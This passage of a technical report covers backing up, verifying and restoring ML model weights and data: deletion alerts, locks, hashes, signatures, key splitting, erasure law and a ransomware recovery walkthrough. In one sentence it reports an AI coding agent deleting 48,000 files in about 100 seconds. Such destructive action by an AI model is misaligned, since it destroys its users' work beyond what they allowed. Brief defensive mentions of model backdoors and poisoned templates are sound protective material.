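If the 17-hour Beijing deletion had run at an even rate, an alarm that stopped it after one hour would have limited it to about 5 TB of the 89 TB. The real rate was probably uneven, since a million small files take much longer to delete than one big file of the same total size. The 5 TB could also have included the most valuable model.

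The command ran overnight, so an alert sent to an office mailbox might have gone unread until morning. The alert needs to reach someone who is on call and has permission to stop the job. NCSC adds that alerts should still arrive if the company's own systems are down, so they can't depend on an email server that the same intruder can switch off.

People are too slow to stop many deletions. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, or about 480 a second. If the storage system had automatically suspended any account that deleted 1,000 files within a minute, it would have stopped the agent after about two seconds, with 98% of the files intact. Such a limit would not stop a single command that deletes a whole volume, as in the PocketOS case, so those commands need a delay or a second person's approval.

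NCSC recommends alerts for deletions, for backups that stop running, and for changes to retention periods, encryption settings or administrator accounts. It advises raising the alert even if the attempt fails, because attackers sometimes target backups before the main systems, and a blocked deletion may be the only warning the owner gets.

Teams that train models often trigger false alarms because they routinely delete terabytes of old checkpoints. People will soon ignore an alarm that goes off every night. The routine clean-up should run under its own login, with a higher deletion limit and permission to delete only old checkpoints, so that everyone else's limit can stay low.

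### What these limits cost

The most visible drawback of checkpoints that a training job can't delete is that they will eventually fill the cluster's storage and may stop the run. Lablup's cluster grew by about 9.3 TB a day, a rate that would fill 200 TB of free space in three weeks. The clean-up program has to delete checkpoints as fast as the job writes them, but it should delete only those that the backup system has already copied or that nobody wants to keep.

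Locks also raise the storage bill. Locking one 980 GB checkpoint a day, each for 30 days, takes about 29 TB, which costs roughly $680 a month at Amazon's price. Locking every checkpoint would cost far more, so it makes sense to lock one a day and let the rest be deleted.

A compliance lock also preserves mistakes until it expires. If an engineer uploads a 20 TB dataset to the wrong place and sets the lock for ten years instead of ten days, the company must either pay about $55,000 for unwanted storage or close the account. AWS lets customers set a maximum lock period, which prevents this, and suggests testing the settings in governance mode first. A shorter lock on each new copy is usually better than a very long lock on one copy, because the company can then delete a mistake within weeks.

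Approval takes staff time. If ten requests a month each take two people 15 minutes, at $150 an hour the company spends $750 a month, far more than it costs to store most models. Researchers who have to wait for permission to delete their own temporary files will also look for ways around the rules, such as sharing an administrator's password. Approval is best reserved for deleting backups and changing how long they are kept, since both are rare and hardly ever urgent. Restoring files is urgent, so requiring several people to approve it may slow recovery.

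Small teams may not have enough people to divide the roles. If a company with three engineers makes one the platform administrator and another the backup operator, somebody will end up with both passwords when one of them is on holiday. A compliance lock suits such a team better than an approval process because it doesn't need a second person. Combined with a separate account for the backups and a portable drive kept disconnected, it gives a small team most of the protection a large company has.

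Someone still has to keep the root password for the backup account. A non-engineer, such as a director or the company's accountant, can keep it in a sealed envelope, as long as they would refuse to read it out to a caller who says it's urgent.

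## How can a team show that a restored file is the right one?

A restored file can open without an error and still be wrong. It may be incomplete because the copying stopped early. It may come from another of the hospital's 30 training runs, which all produced files of the same size, probably with similar names. Or an intruder may have altered the file before the backup software copied it. To rule these out, the team needs to compare the file with a record made while the original was still intact.

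### Hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. The most common kind, SHA-256, is 64 characters long whether the file contains three letters or 140 GB of weights. Changing one digit of one weight produces a completely different hash. Nobody has published a way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the restored file's hash matches the one recorded when the hospital approved the model, the restored file is identical to the approved one.

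The reference hash has to be out of the intruder's reach. An intruder who alters the weights can calculate a new hash in minutes and replace the old one if it is stored beside the file. Reference hashes therefore belong in the locked backup account or on paper. If a model consists of 30 files, the team can list their hashes and hash the list, which leaves a single line to print.

Checking a file's hash adds almost no time if the software computes it during the copy. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) downloaded 140 GB to a cloud server in 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to that time. Reading the file again after the download to hash it took another 20 minutes, although a server with a faster disk would need less.

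### Signatures

A digital signature shows who vouched for a hash. As *Sentry* (2025) describes, the signing program hashes the file and then signs the short hash. It signs with a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder can change both a file and its hash but can't sign the new hash without the private key. A team can therefore keep a signed list of hashes next to the files, as long as it stores the private key somewhere else.

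Kliukovkin points out two ways an attacker who controls the storage can get around a careless signature check. The attacker can delete the signature, so a missing signature has to count as a failure. The attacker can also substitute an older version of the model, which still has a valid signature. A team can easily restore the wrong version by accident too, because a backup store is full of old signed versions. The team should check that the file's hash matches the version it wants, as well as checking the signature.

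Signatures may also become less secure over time. A large quantum computer would be able to break ECDSA, the method *Sentry* gives as an example, and the American guidance described below recommends quantum-resistant signatures for training data. A printed SHA-256 hash doesn't depend on any key, so it is a useful second check on files that the owner means to keep for ten years.

### A record for one fine-tune

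A team can identify files by their hashes, but it needs a provenance record to see how the files fit together. It can use the same record to restore a model or to train it again.

| Field | What to write down | Use in restoring | Use in retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files produced | Name, size and hash of every file | Identifies the right copy | None, because a new run gives new hashes |
| Base model | Name, exact version, hash | Finds the base that an adapter needs | Starting point |
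| Dataset version | Hash, date, number of records | Identifies the right copy | Training input |
| Code commit | Identifier of the exact code version | Prepares the model's input as before | Runs the same training |
| Settings | Learning rate, passes over the data, adapter rank, chosen checkpoint | Some are needed to load an adapter | Avoids a new search |
| Seeds | The actual numbers | None | Same shuffle and starting weights |
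| Software and hardware | Library versions, type and number of chips | Explains small differences in output | Brings the new model closer to the old |
| Evaluation results | Scores, hash of the test set, sample outputs | Shows whether the model behaves as before | Standard for the new model to meet |
| Approver | Name, date, signature | Shows which of the 30 runs went into use | Shows who should approve the replacement |

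Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a similar list and add the start and end times and a hash of the training log. They would record some details, including the random seeds, only as hashes. That works for checking a supplier's claims, which is their purpose. Recovery requires the values themselves, because a hash can only confirm a setting that someone remembers.

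The training script can fill in most of these fields at the end of each run, so a person only has to add the evaluation and the approval. The finished record takes a few kilobytes and belongs with the backups.

### Signing the whole model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes the main standard for signing models. Under this standard, the signer puts the hashes of all a model's files into one list and signs the list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The signature is in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model.

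Signing every file matters because the weights only partly determine a model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates, the files that arrange a user's text into the form the model expects. The attack gets past a signature that covers only the weights, but the user can detect it by checking a signature on the whole bundle when running the model.

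Several large companies have adopted the standard. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM and Cohere followed, according to OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026), and Red Hat made the signing software generally available to its customers in 2026 (Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:8437*). In OpenSSF's July 2026 podcast *Signing the Future*, Maruseac says that Kaggle's software signs models as people upload them. He expected version 1.2 of the tool soon. Version 2 is meant to combine the signature with statements about a model's evaluation and ancestry.

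Most published models probably still have no signature. The available figures cover signed commits, or signed changes to a project's contents. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), which predates the OpenSSF standard, found them in 132 of 63,182 model projects on Hugging Face, or 0.2%. For software in general, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6% of 5.9 billion commits. A team that downloads a base model should calculate its hash the same day, because the publisher may never provide a signature.

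The checking software has had faults too. Version 1.0 of the OpenSSF tool could report that verification had passed when it had failed, a bug fixed in 1.0.1 (Sigstore's *Releases*). In July 2026 CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-54787* described a flaw in a related library that made it accept files signed with an already expired key. The flaw was rated low severity, and version 1.2.1 fixes it. A team can test for the first kind of fault by changing one byte in a spare copy of a model and checking that the tool rejects it.

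### Records of how a file was made

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of rules for recording how software was built. Its lowest level requires only that a record exists, while higher levels protect the record and the build from tampering (SLSA's *Tracks*). Version 1.2, the current one, added rules for source code (SLSA's *What's new*). A related project, in-toto, provides a format for signed statements, called attestations, about each step. For example, an attestation could record that a particular program made a weights file from a particular dataset.

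Both were designed for ordinary software. OpenSSF's report for early 2026 describes a new group that is still working out how to apply SLSA to machine learning, where a model may pass through many more stages than a program does. A small team restoring its own files can rely on the record above and a signed list of hashes. Formal attestations are more useful when a customer or regulator has to check the record without trusting the team.

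For datasets, many teams use Data Version Control (DVC), a free tool that stores a small pointer to each dataset alongside the code, so that one commit identifies both. The pointer contains a hash of the dataset, so a team that restores its code can identify which dataset it lost, but it still needs a backup to recover the data. lakeFS bought DVC in November 2025 (lakeFS, 2025), and DVC's announcement promises that the tool will stay open source.

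DVC also saves time by rerunning only the steps whose declared inputs have changed, but people often leave inputs out. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, replayed 38,083 commits from 714 public projects. In 31% of the projects, DVC's rule would have reused an old result at least once after the code or settings behind it had changed. Evaluation steps were the most prone to this, so the score in a provenance record may belong to an earlier version of the model or the test. Automatically adding the code files that each step imports to its declared inputs cut the share of affected commits from 3.3% to 0.4%.

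### The NSA and CISA guidance

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, which recommends hashing datasets, signing the original version, and having each person who changes the data sign the change. It also recommends keeping a signed, append-only log of changes. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the team should abort the run and audit the data.

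Much of the guidance helps with backups and restoring, although it doesn't cover either. For example, it recommends storing an edited record as a new entry, which leaves the earlier version available after an attack.

Hashes also help when a team has to download a dataset again from a list of links. Anyone can buy an expired web address and put new content there. According to the guidance, an attacker could buy enough addresses to poison some well-known image datasets for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. If the team has kept a hash of each original image, it can detect and discard the replacements.

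### The restore test

The team checks hashes before opening any restored file, because some model files can run code as soon as a program opens them. It compares each file's hash with the list kept outside the cluster and looks for listed files missing from the restore. No file with an unexplained mismatch should go into use.

Next, an engineer loads the model on a machine with no network connection and no stored passwords. Python's "pickle" format, which many training programs still use for checkpoints, can contain instructions as well as numbers. The SafeTensors format holds only the numbers and a description of them. According to *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026), Microsoft's Azure requires SafeTensors and a security scan before customers can import a model from Hugging Face. Safe loading matters most for files that have no trusted hash, since a file that matches its trusted hash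 is no more dangerous than the original.

The engineer then gives the model a fixed set of prompts and compares its answers with stored ones. When the hospital approves a model, it could run 50 invented patient notes through the model and save the letters. The model should always pick the most likely token instead of choosing at random, and the software should process one note at a time. On the same software and chips, the letters should normally be identical. On other chips, rounding differences can change the wording, so it helps to also save the model's probabilities for the first few words, which should barely change.

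| Hashes | Letters | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Identical | The right model, correctly set up |
| Match | Slightly different | Other chips or software |
| Match | Very different | The wrong base model, template or setting |
| Differ | Identical | Somebody saved the model in another format, or altered it subtly |
| Differ | Very different | The wrong run, or a damaged or altered file |

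The full evaluation comes last because it takes longest. If the hashes and letters match, the original results still apply, so the hospital can run only its automatic tests and skip the doctors' review that a retrained model would need.

Compression is a common reason for a mismatch even when no one has tampered with the file. Many people run quantized models, which store each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, and a signature on the original weights doesn't cover the smaller file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of such files and found none that recorded the full software set-up used for the compression. They tried to recreate the usual 4-bit files for four of the collections from the published details, and none matched. After they supplied two missing details, seven of eight compressed files matched exactly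 on ordinary processors, but only five did on Arm chips. A team that uses a quantized model should back up and hash that exact file, even though it could make another from the full weights.

### Choosing a clean copy

Suppose the hospital discovers on 14 April that an intruder has had access since 3 March. Restoring everything from 2 March would be simple, but it would throw away six weeks of work that is probably mostly sound. It would be better to choose which version of each file to restore based on whether that file was supposed to change.

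The final weights of a model in use shouldn't change. If a hospital approved the model in January and recorded its hash then, any copy with that hash is good, including one made yesterday.

The doctors' corrections change every day, so a recent copy has no earlier hash to match. The hospital can take the copy from 2 March as its base and have software list everything that differs in the latest one. If there were 4,000 corrections in March and 5,000 now, the list might contain 1,000 new corrections and 15 old ones that have been edited since. Checking all 1,015 at a minute each would take 17 hours, while redoing the 1,000 new ones at five minutes each would take 83 hours. With a signed log of changes, the doctors could start by checking the changes made through accounts the intruder had used.

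Models trained during those six weeks are harder to verify. Their hashes show only that the files haven't changed since they were hashed, and the intruder may have tampered with them before then. The hospital can compare the data and code with the versions from 2 March, but someone could also have altered a checkpoint during the run. For a fine-tune that cost $800 in chip time, it is safer to check the inputs and train again.

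The date of entry is rarely so clear. The intruder may have been there before the earliest trace in the logs, so the team should allow a margin. A nightly list of hashes can help narrow down the date. For 10,000 files, each list is about 1 MB, so the team can keep years of them, long after the backups have expired. If a weights file's hash changed on the night of 20 February and nobody had a reason to change the file, the intruder was probably there before March.

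If a test can detect the damage, the team can use a binary search to find the last good copy. With 60 daily copies, it tests the middle one, discards the half that can't contain the last good copy, and repeats, which takes about six tests. This works only if every copy made after the damage fails the test. Saved daily scores may also give a hint, since the NSA guidance treats a sudden change in a model's performance as a more likely sign of attack than a slow one. But an intruder could make small changes over weeks, and some changes don't affect ordinary test scores.

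If every copy was made after the intruder arrived and no trusted hash exists, the team has no clean copy to choose. It can download the base model again, review the data as thoroughly as it can, and retrain.

### Bad files with valid signatures

A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. If an attacker poisoned the training data before the approval, the poisoned model will still have a valid signature. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the OpenSSF standard, gives the example of the SolarWinds attack, in which malicious code went undetected for months partly because it had a valid signature.

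Signing the data shows which doctor entered a correction, but not whether the correction was right. Tan and colleagues note that integrity checks can't rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Testing the model with fifty fixed prompts would almost certainly miss a backdoor.

Checking only that signatures are valid is weaker than also checking what they refer to. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tried nine ways of cheating or misleading a release check, such as presenting test results from an earlier version of a model. Checking only for valid signatures stopped three. Also comparing the signer, the date and the exact file versions stopped eight, missing only an undeclared input.

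All of these checks apply to stored files, but a model can also change after it is loaded. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports a warning from the security company Eclypsium that attackers could alter a running model through the computer's firmware or system software. The stored weights would still match their hash. Running the fixed prompts on the live system every day would reveal a crude change, but probably not one aimed at a few particular requests.

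## Do more copies make theft easier and lawful deletion harder?

Every spare copy of a model or dataset gives thieves another target and the owner another file to find if the law requires the data to be deleted. Encryption removes much of the risk of theft and can help with deletion, but a company that encrypts its backups can lose them all by losing a key.

### How many copies RAND allows

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, gives detailed advice on keeping valuable weights secret. RAND interviewed about 30 experts and set out five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker. The advice covers only the theft of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. RAND calls protection against loss important but leaves it out.

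| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rules on copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | Encrypted, on servers only; the company blocks stray copies or regularly searches for them |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | A small number of centrally managed locations; several people, including a senior executive, approve any full copy; at most 20 people can make one |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated machines only; hardware limits how much data can leave, for example 5% of the weights' size per year |
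| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely isolated network or special tamper-proof hardware; nobody can recover a lost key |

RAND recommends keeping few copies of the weights because thieves can steal them from one poorly guarded copy, however well the company protects the rest. The experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

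A company can follow RAND's advice to keep few copies and still have a spare or two, as long as it protects them as strongly as the original. Level 3 expressly allows separate copies for training, research and production, and level 4 allows several isolated sites with a copy at each.

Routine backups fit the advice less well. An ordinary backup program reads every file it copies, but at level 3 even authorized staff can't read the weights directly, except on an isolated network or under a tight limit on output. The approval rule is easier to follow, because a finished model doesn't change and its spare copy needs approval only once. For a training run with daily backups, RAND's wording seems to let a company approve seven backup slots in advance and reuse them.

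Restoring the weights also becomes a problem at level 4. If only 5% of the weights' size can leave a site each year, sending a spare copy to another site over the network would take 20 years. Somebody would presumably have to carry it there, which would need an exception to the ban on storage devices near the machines. At level 5, RAND puts security well ahead of availability, although it said in 2024 that nobody could yet reach that level.

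RAND's later work hasn't changed this advice. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the levels to research ideas, which are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across documents, code and people's heads. RAND still describes weights as something a company can centralize on secured servers. AI companies publish some of their own measures. Anthropic, for example, announced in May 2025 that it was limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights.

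### Encrypted copies and separate keys

An encrypted backup is useless to a thief without the key, so a spare copy adds little to the risk of theft if the key is stored elsewhere. The running model is an easier target because its server has to decrypt the weights to use them.

The key store needs its own login, just as the backup store does. Many cloud companies offer to manage a customer's keys, but that won't stop a thief whose stolen password opens both stores.

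Destroying the key also destroys the backup, because even a locked copy is useless without it. The owner therefore needs spare copies of the key as well as the weights, and each spare key is one more thing to steal.

### Splitting a key among several people

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a solution to this problem, called secret sharing. It splits a key among several people so that, for example, any three of five can restore it but any two learn nothing about it. It works because it takes three points to determine a parabola.

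Suppose the key is the number 42. The software picks two random numbers, here 5 and 3, and uses them to define a curve:

$$y = 42 + 5x + 3x^2.$$

It gives each of the five people one point on the curve and then deletes the curve and the key.

| Holder ($x$) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share ($y$) | 50 | 64 | 84 | 110 | 142 |

Any three holders can reconstruct the curve and find its height at $x = 0$, which is the key. For holders 1, 2 and 3, the calculation comes to

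$$3 \times 50 - 3 \times 64 + 84 = 42.$$

Two holders cannot recover the key, because many parabolas pass through their two points and each has a different height at zero. In this toy version, holder 2 could still work out that the key is even, because 64 is even and the curve adds an even amount to the key at $x = 2$. Real software avoids such leaks by making the numbers wrap around at a large prime, as hours do on a clock.

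The company splits the key, not the 140 GB file. A share of a 256-bit key is about as long as the key, so each holder can keep theirs on a printed card.

To see what splitting achieves, suppose each person has a 10% chance of losing what they hold and a 10% chance of having it stolen, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance that a thief gets it |
|---|---|---|
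| One person holds the key | 10% | 10% |
| Five people each hold the whole key | 0.001% | 41% |
| Any two of five can restore it | 0.05% | 8% |
| Any three of five can restore it | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must take part | 41% | 0.001% |

Giving each of five holders the whole key almost rules out losing it but makes theft likely, and splitting the key so that all five are needed does the opposite. Requiring any three of the five makes both loss and theft less than a tenth as likely as with one holder. A company that fears loss more than theft can require any two instead.

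Real risks are less independent than this. If all five people keep their shares in the same password manager, one break-in or outage affects them all. The holders also have to combine their shares on some computer, and an intruder on that computer gets the whole key. That computer should have no network connection, and the holders should practise combining their shares on it, since a share that nobody has tested may be unreadable.

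When key holders leave, the owner can split the key again and give new holders new shares, but the old shares can still be combined, so three former employees could restore the key. The only fix is to encrypt the backup with a new key, which the owner can't do to an immutable copy until its lock expires.

### When theft matters more than loss

Once a developer has released a model openly, RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of it. The owner can keep as many as it likes and probably shouldn't encrypt them, because encryption would add the risk of losing the key without any benefit.

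A fine-tune on private data is different because attackers may be able to extract or infer personal data used in training, according to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities (EDPB (2024)). The hospital should therefore guard its weights about as carefully as the letters used to train them. If it loses the weights but keeps the recipe and data, it can retrain for about $33,000, but it can't undo a leak of patients' details. Two encrypted copies with a split key seem a reasonable compromise.

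For a frontier model, theft may well be the larger risk. Suppose retraining costs $85 million, the earlier estimate for the chips behind Llama 3.1 405B, and theft would cause $1 billion in damage. If a spare copy removes a 1% yearly chance of losing everything, it saves $850,000 a year on average. The copy is then worth keeping only if it adds less than 0.085 percentage points to the yearly chance of theft. An encrypted drive in a guarded vault might meet that standard more easily than a copy in an ordinary cloud account.

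The $1 billion is a guess, and much of the damage could fall on people outside the company. RAND worries about misuse serious enough to affect national security. A company that counted only its own losses would probably keep too many copies or guard them too lightly.

### Erasing one person from a backup

Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people have their personal data erased "without undue delay" in certain cases, such as when they withdraw the consent that its use depends on. Article 32 requires organizations to protect personal data, including, where appropriate, by being able to restore access to it promptly after an incident. A locked backup helps with Article 32 but makes Article 17 harder to follow, because nobody can remove one patient's data from the backup until the lock expires.

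Regulators have mostly accepted a compromise. According to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), altering a backup may not always be advisable, because organizations need it intact after attacks such as ransomware. In that case, the organization should keep track of erasure requests and apply them to any system it restores.

That report draws on answers from 764 organizations, and half of the authorities that responded raised concerns about backups. Many organizations had no procedure for them and waited for old backups to expire or be overwritten. One authority found it hard to tell whether an organization that deleted data in stages over long periods had acted without undue delay. The EDPB may issue guidance on what "undue delay" means for backups, but for now a team can't be sure how long it can keep a backup locked.

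The British regulator is more explicit. ICO's *Right to erasure* says the duty to erase data covers backups as well as live systems, but accepts that data may stay in a backup until the organization overwrites it on an established schedule. Until then, the organization must put the data "beyond use", meaning it must not use the backup for any other purpose. It must also tell people clearly what will happen to the backup copies.

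For the hospital, this means keeping a list of erased records. Suppose the hospital deletes a patient's letters from the training data on 10 March, an intruder wipes the server on 20 March, and staff restore the copy from 1 March. That copy still contains the letters, so the new model will learn from them unless staff delete them again before the next training run. The list has to survive the attack too, so the hospital should copy it as often as it copies the doctors' corrections. The list should contain record numbers rather than names, and the hospital needs to keep it for as long as it keeps its oldest backup.

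Organizations can refuse some deletion requests. The ICO gives the example of a healthcare provider that needs a former patient's records in case of a legal claim. The provider could probably use this exception to keep the medical record, but it would have a harder time justifying the copy in its training data on the same grounds.

### Deleting data by destroying its key

A company can make data in an immutable copy unreadable without changing the copy. It encrypts each person's records with a separate key before backing them up, and destroys the key if that person asks for erasure. Every backup of that person's records then becomes unreadable at once, including offline ones. NIST recognizes a similar technique, called cryptographic erase, for wiping storage devices.

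One 32-byte key for each of the hospital's 5,000 letters takes up only 160 KB in total. But the hospital must keep the keys in a store it can change, and if it makes immutable copies of that store, someone could recover a destroyed key from one of them. The hospital might keep backups of the key store for only seven days, so that an erasure becomes final after a week. It would then have only a week to notice that an intruder had deleted the keys, which is a good reason to set an alert for mass deletions from the store.

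The method works better for source records than for files made from them. A prepared training dataset often mixes many people's text in shuffled order, so a separate key for each person is impractical. It is simpler to lock only the encrypted source records for long periods, and to keep the prepared dataset briefly and rebuild it when necessary.

Licensed data is easier to delete, because the company can encrypt everything from the same publisher with one key and destroy that key when the licence ends. The contract should state whether destroying the key counts as returning or deleting the data, how long the company may keep backups, and whether it may keep using models it has already trained on the data.

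Regulators may differ on whether destroying a key legally counts as erasure. Destroying the key fits the ICO's idea of putting data beyond use if no copy of the key survives and the encryption remains secure. If five people hold shares of the key and any three can restore it, at least three must destroy their shares, and the company should keep a record that they did.

### Orders to delete a model

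Erasing a person's records doesn't change the weights a model has already learned from them. The EDPB says that when a developer has used personal data unlawfully, an authority may order it to erase part of the dataset or, if that isn't possible, the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order must be proportionate, and the authority may consider whether retraining would fix the problem.

It often would for a cheap fine-tune. The hospital could leave out the unlawful records and train again for about $800 in chip time, plus staff costs. A developer that trained its base model on the data would have to spend millions, so it has more reason to argue that deleting the model is disproportionate.

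American regulators have ordered such deletions since 2019. That year the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, required the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete unlawfully collected Facebook data. The company also had to delete any algorithms that came "in whole or in part" from the data, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). In 2021 the FTC gave the photo company Everalbum ninety days to destroy the models it had developed from users' data. Locke Lord (2024), another law firm, lists similar terms for Kurbo, Ring and Edmodo by 2023. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how the remedy later extended beyond unlawfully collected data and how other enforcers and litigants began to use it.

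The FTC may now be ordering deletion less often. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that the settlement doesn't require anyone to delete data, although one commissioner said the FTC hadn't ruled out any options. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, deleted the photos and the models trained on them anyway, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). It isn't publicly known whether other companies still have models derived from the photos.

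An order to delete a model within ninety days would be hard to meet if the owner had locked the weights for a year. On Amazon's storage, the owner could delete the locked files in time only by closing the account, which would also destroy every other backup in it. If each model were encrypted with its own key, the owner could destroy that key instead, provided the regulator accepts this as deletion.

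Provenance records limit how much the owner has to delete. If the hospital can show that only two of its ten adapters were trained on the disputed letters, it has a good case for keeping the other eight. Without those records, it may have to delete all ten.

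## What should a team do after an attack?

The team should first stop the damage, because preserving a file costs far less than rebuilding it. Starting repairs too early can overwrite recoverable files and evidence of how the intruder got in.

Larkfield is an invented 40-person company that handles warranty claims for makers of household appliances. It has three fine-tuned models: one sorts claims, one writes replies to customers, and one summarizes phone calls. It trained all three on the same dataset of claims that its staff had corrected. The model that writes replies also searches a vector index of product manuals. Larkfield keeps all of this on one cluster and backs it up every Sunday night to a separate off-site account.

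On a Thursday night, an intruder with a stolen administrator password starts a ransomware program on the cluster. The program writes an encrypted copy of each file and deletes the original. The newest off-site backup is four days old.

### The first hours

If the ransomware is still running when the on-call engineer gets the alert, the engineer should try to pause it instead of killing it. Ransomware that makes a new key for each run, as ENCFORGE does, has to hold that key in memory while it works, and a specialist may be able to extract it. But if pausing takes more than a moment, the engineer should kill the ransomware, because the chance of finding a key is small and the team loses more files every minute.

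The engineer then disconnects the cluster from the network but leaves the machines on. Turning them off would erase their memory and could also destroy a model. Linux keeps a deleted file on the disk for as long as a program has it open, so a server that was running one of the models may still have the deleted weights file, but only until it restarts.

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) notes that watching an attacker or investigating more thoroughly can conflict with recovering quickly. Larkfield has little to gain from watching an intruder who can still delete files. NIST also advises searching machines that seem unaffected, since the attack may otherwise continue there. It suggests putting one person in charge. NIST's *Ransomware Risk Management* (2026) warns that ransomware can disable email, so staff may need another way to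 reach each other. A printed list of phone numbers is enough for 40 people.

Larkfield's own automatic jobs are the next danger. On Sunday the backup system would copy the encrypted files and delete the oldest good copy to make room. A synchronized folder would spread the damage, and the nightly clean-up might delete an old checkpoint that is now the only one left. The engineer suspends all these jobs and extends the locks on the existing backups.

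Nobody should write to the affected disks while deleted files may still be recoverable, so the team has to stop training jobs and restore files to other disks. Recovery is more likely from hard disks than from solid-state drives, which often clear freed space automatically. Many companies don't have enough spare storage to restore files elsewhere. *Most Firms Unable to Recover Quickly from Ransomware* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that storage ran short in 82% of cases handled by Fenix24, a company that helps victims recover, so data could not be restored without overwriting evidence.

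The evidence includes images of the disks, the logs, the ransom note and the ransomware itself. Larkfield should also keep the encrypted files, because police sometimes obtain a gang's decryption keys years later. NIST recommends keeping a record of what the responders do, which can be a paper logbook, and telling human resources if an insider was responsible.

Staff then replace passwords and access tokens from a clean machine, since an infected one could pass the new passwords to the intruder. They start with the login system and the backup account, then move to cloud accounts and the tokens in training scripts. This can take longer than expected. According to Mascellino, 94% of Fenix24's clients had backup systems that relied on the same login directory the attacker took over, and 99.2% had no written plan for recovering that directory. Getting one trustworthy login system working took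 about a fifth of the first two days.

### Finding surviving copies

On Friday the staff list what is left. They need to look for more than weights and datasets. According to Slater-Robins, an AI recovery also has to cover prompts, configurations, login systems and other companies' services. Some of the most useful copies may be ones nobody made as backups.

| Where Larkfield's staff looked | What they found |
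|---|---|
| Sunday's off-site copy | The claims sorter, the previous reply writer, the dataset, the index, and the code as of Sunday |
| An engineer's laptop | Code and settings for a new reply writer, trained on Wednesday |
| An outside firm that checks corrections | Corrections from Monday to Wednesday |
| A public model hub | The exact base models for the sorter and the reply writer |
| The server that ran the call summarizer | The summarizer's weights, on a local disk |

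Other companies might find a model on a customer's servers, or an old dataset that somebody sent to a research partner. Software for downloading public models usually keeps a copy in a hidden folder on each machine. If a publisher has withdrawn the version that an adapter needs, there may still be a copy on a colleague's laptop.

Staff should copy any surviving files they find to clean storage and hash them before anyone uses them. After the recovery, they should delete stray copies or protect them like the rest, because stray copies are easy to steal.

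The summarizer shows the limits of this search. An engineer built it two years ago and has since left, and nobody added its folder to the backup or recorded its hash. The intruder had administrator rights on the summarizer's server from Monday. The weights look normal, but Larkfield cannot show that they are the originals. It can still run them on an isolated machine to summarize a hundred old calls, and compare those summaries with those from a replacement model.

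### What to restore first

Logins, clean machines and storage come first because everything else needs them. After that, each service needs its own set of files. The claims sorter is the first model to restore because it saves Larkfield the most money. It needs its base model, its adapter, the template that arranges each claim, and the code that runs it. It can run without the dataset, which can wait until somebody is ready to retrain.

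This order is easy to work out for three models but much harder for a large company. Mascellino reports that none of Fenix24's clients knew all their applications and dependencies. The closest they had to a full list was often a database that the attack had destroyed along with everything else, so a list of dependencies belongs in the off-site copy too.

In the meantime, Larkfield's staff sort claims by hand and use a commercial model to draft replies and summarize calls. Before using the model, the company has to check that its contracts allow it to send customers' data to the model's provider. Larkfield also has to find out how the intruder got the administrator's password before it puts any restored system into service, because otherwise the same person could wipe the new cluster.

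### Restore, retrain, replace or abandon

For each lost artifact, a team can add up what each way back would cost:

$$\text{work} + (\text{days until it is ready} \times \text{loss per day}) + \text{cost of a different result}.$$

Work means staff time and chips. The last term is zero for an exact copy. For a retrained model or a newer base model, it covers additional work such as extra checks and new approvals. If people need the original weights, for example to explain an old decision, the team needs a restored copy. Otherwise, the team takes the cheapest option, or abandons the artifact if every option costs more than the artifact is worth.

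The table shows this calculation for Larkfield. Staff time costs $150 an hour, and the chip costs come from the earlier estimates for models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The other figures are invented.

| Option | Staff | Chips | Approval | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims sorter: restore | $1,200 | none | none | 1 day, $2,000 | $3,200 |
| Claims sorter: retrain | $6,000 | $300 | $10,000 | 21 days, $42,000 | $58,300 |
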